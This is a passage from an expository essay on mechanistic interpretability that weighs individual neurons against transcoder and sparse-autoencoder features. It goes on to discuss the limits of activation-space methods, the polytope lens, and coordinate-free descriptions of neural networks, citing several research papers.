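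Now suppose two ReLU neurons have pre-activations of 2 and −1, so their activations are (2, 0). If we rotate the pre-activations before applying ReLU, we get (1, −2), which ReLU turns into (1, 0). Rotating back gives (0.8, 0.6) instead of (2, 0). The layer now computes something different because ReLU acts on each neuron separately and a rotation mixes them.

We can reorder a ReLU network's neurons, or double a neuron's input weights and bias and halve its output weights, without changing the network's behaviour. In most ReLU networks, these are the only kinds of change to the weights that leave the behaviour exactly the same. The exceptions are networks that could do the same job with fewer parameters. Trained networks may be close to these exceptions, since they are often easy to prune.

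The rotation shows that the network calculates neuron by neuron, but not that each neuron has one meaning. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) provides some evidence on that question. Transcoders are designed to replace neurons, but some of their features have encoder and decoder vectors that both closely match those of a single neuron. Across 13 public transcoders, these "neuron features" made up a substantial share of the active features in late layers, and in the Gemma 3 transcoders they accounted for more than half of all activations there.

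Shabalin and Piotrowski go further and claim that only neuron features correspond reliably to anything in the underlying MLP, which seems too strong given their own figures. They trained transcoders from different random starts and checked which features recurred. Neuron features made up 78% of the recurring features in transcoders with about 32,000 features, but only 48% in those with a million. (Weighted by how often the features were active, the share was 77 to 79% at both sizes.) Larger transcoders evidently find some stable structure that single neurons don't capture.

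Neurons also did worse on specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, then checked whether the text that most strongly activated each one contained the phrase. The text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features, but in almost none for neurons. A neuron's strongest activations were about as consistent in meaning as a transcoder feature's, but its weaker ones were noticeably less consistent. Neurons therefore seem to be reasonable units for interpreting strong activations in late layers, but poor ones for rare, specific concepts.

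### What activations leave open

Direction-based methods are limited too, because the patterns they find in a layer's activations may not be the ones the model uses. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed*, distinguish "features of the activations", which help to summarise the activations, from "features of the model", which the model's computations depend on. They argue that methods that study one layer in isolation will tend to find features of the activations. The argument applies both to SAEs and to labelling a neuron by the texts that activate it.

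Data can contain structure that a model never uses. Suppose a model receives two numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but treats them as unrelated. The activations will still contain the curve, and a dictionary may assign features to different parts of it. Heap and colleagues may have found an extreme case of this when they got readable labels from random networks.

Sparsity can also favour the wrong way of dividing activations into features. Suppose a layer represents red and blue squares and circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE can describe each object with one active feature, such as "red square", or with two, such as "red" and "square". The sparsity penalty favours the first option, even though the later layers use the second. In another model with the same activations, later layers could use the combinations, so the activations alone can't determine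 which description is right.

The calculation itself can also leave patterns that don't matter. Two ReLU neurons can compute the absolute value of x:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

When x is 3, their activations are (3, 0), and when x is −3, they are (0, 3). An SAE would probably find one direction for positive numbers and one for negative numbers. But if the next layer uses only the sum, the sign of x makes no difference to it. We can see this from the output weights, which are both 1. Chughtai and Bushnaq give a larger example in which ten neurons together approximate x², and only one of the ten dimensions matters to the next layer. In a real layer, thousands of such calculations could share neurons, which would make the important directions much harder to find.

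One good reply from readers of the post was that researchers can check whether a model uses a feature by changing the feature and observing the output. Another was that "red square" is a useful description even if the model stores colour and shape separately. Anyone who wants the effect of red can combine the effects of red squares and red circles.

Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that one could defend any set of axes this way, including individual neurons, since every feature is some combination of them. If researchers have to study the later computation to find the right features, the activations weren't enough. Their argument seems right about what activations can establish, but it is less damaging to SAEs as practical tools, because a rough list of concepts can be useful even if the model divides them differently. Chughtai and Bushnaq agree that the argument isn't conclusive, which is why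 they put "may" in the title.

They consider transcoders a step in the right direction, but not a complete solution. If an MLP block only rotated the curve in the earlier example, a transcoder could still learn features for parts of the curve, because those features would help it predict the block's output.

### Features that don't form a dictionary

Knowing exactly which directions the later layers read might not be enough to combine them into one dictionary. Suppose a layer represents size by (1, 0), furriness by (0, 1) and bears by (0.8, 0.6), and a different later neuron reads each direction. When the text mentions a bear, the activation is (0.8, 0.6). The neurons then read 0.8 for size, 0.6 for furriness and 1 for bear, and all three directions are features of the model.

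An SAE has to reconstruct the activation by adding up its entries. The bear entry at a strength of 1 gives (0.8, 0.6), which is the whole activation. Size at 0.8 and furriness at 0.6 together give the same result. Using all three at these strengths gives (1.6, 1.2), twice the activation.

Halving the strengths corrects the total but makes the connections harder to interpret. The neuron that reads the bear direction now gets 0.5 from the bear entry, 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 from the size entry and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 from the furriness entry. These add up to the correct value of 1, but a single feature now appears as three connections, and none of the entries matches the strength that the later neurons read.

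The dictionary could instead contain only size and furriness, but then the bear neuron would need a connection to every attribute, as the elephant circuit does in the earlier example. Parameter decomposition avoids this choice. Nobody knows how common such cases are in large models, though it would be surprising if all of a model's circuits could share one dictionary.

### When strength changes the meaning

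Nonlinearities can make a feature's meaning depend on its strength, although researchers who interpret directions usually assume that strength only affects how much of the feature is present. Suppose a direction is present at strength s, and two later ReLU neurons have pre-activations of s and 2s − 3. Their activations are (1, 0) when s is 1 and (3, 3) when s is 3. Tripling the strength changes the direction of the later activations as well as their size, because the second neuron turns on when s passes 1.5.

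*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) bases an account of meaning on this effect. Each ReLU neuron divides the possible activations into those that turn it on and those that leave it off. Together, the neurons divide the space of activations into many flat-sided regions called polytopes. Within a polytope, the same neurons are always on, so the network behaves linearly and a direction has the same effect throughout, though it may have a different effect in another polytope.

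The evidence for this view is mixed. Black and colleagues found slightly more polytope boundaries per unit of distance between images of different classes than between images of the same class in a trained image classifier, but not in an untrained one. Training therefore seems to place boundaries where meanings differ. But they also expected the classifier's prediction to change mainly where boundaries were dense, and when they scaled activations up, it often changed where there were few boundaries. Directions they found in GPT-2 small and the image classifier mostly kept a consistent meaning across polytopes.

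Polytopes therefore seem to limit what a direction can mean without replacing directions altogether. They are also hard to use because their number grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and Black and colleagues were unsure whether the approach was worth the effort. Normalisation probably reduces the problem in transformers by removing most changes in the overall size of the stream, but a feature's strength relative to the others can still matter. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons are more consistent at their strongest activations, which also suggests that strength affects meaning.

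### How much freedom to allow

If neurons and directions both have these problems, one might look for a description that doesn't depend on any choice of axes. In *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory*, Wentworth considers what would be left if researchers could relabel each layer's activations in any smooth, reversible way, including ways that bend the space.

Near any given activation, the only thing left would be the number of independent quantities one layer passes to the next. If two layers with 512 dimensions each are linked only through a summary of 22 numbers, relabelling cannot change that count. Over larger regions, some facts about shape would also remain, such as whether the inputs that produce a given output form a line or a loop. Wentworth guesses that low-dimensional summaries would provide a bit less than half of what interpretability needs.

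With so much freedom to choose coordinates, one can always find some in which a layer has few connections, so we learn nothing about the network by finding a sparse description. This would undermine most comparisons between neurons and learned features, which count how many units or connections each kind of circuit needs. One reader objected that ReLU already singles out the neurons, but Wentworth replied that this is not enough if curved coordinates are allowed.

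*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about causal abstraction, which matches a network's internal states to the steps of a proposed algorithm. If the maps between the two can be arbitrarily complicated, then under reasonable assumptions any network matches any algorithm, so a match provides no evidence about how the network works.

So researchers have to restrict the coordinates they allow and justify the restriction. Wentworth suggests excluding coordinates that would change completely after a small change to the weights. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which excludes the most extreme relabellings but assumes that models represent features linearly. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how much accuracy should justify a more complicated map. Using the neurons as they are avoids that decision because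 it needs no map, but individual neurons often have several meanings.
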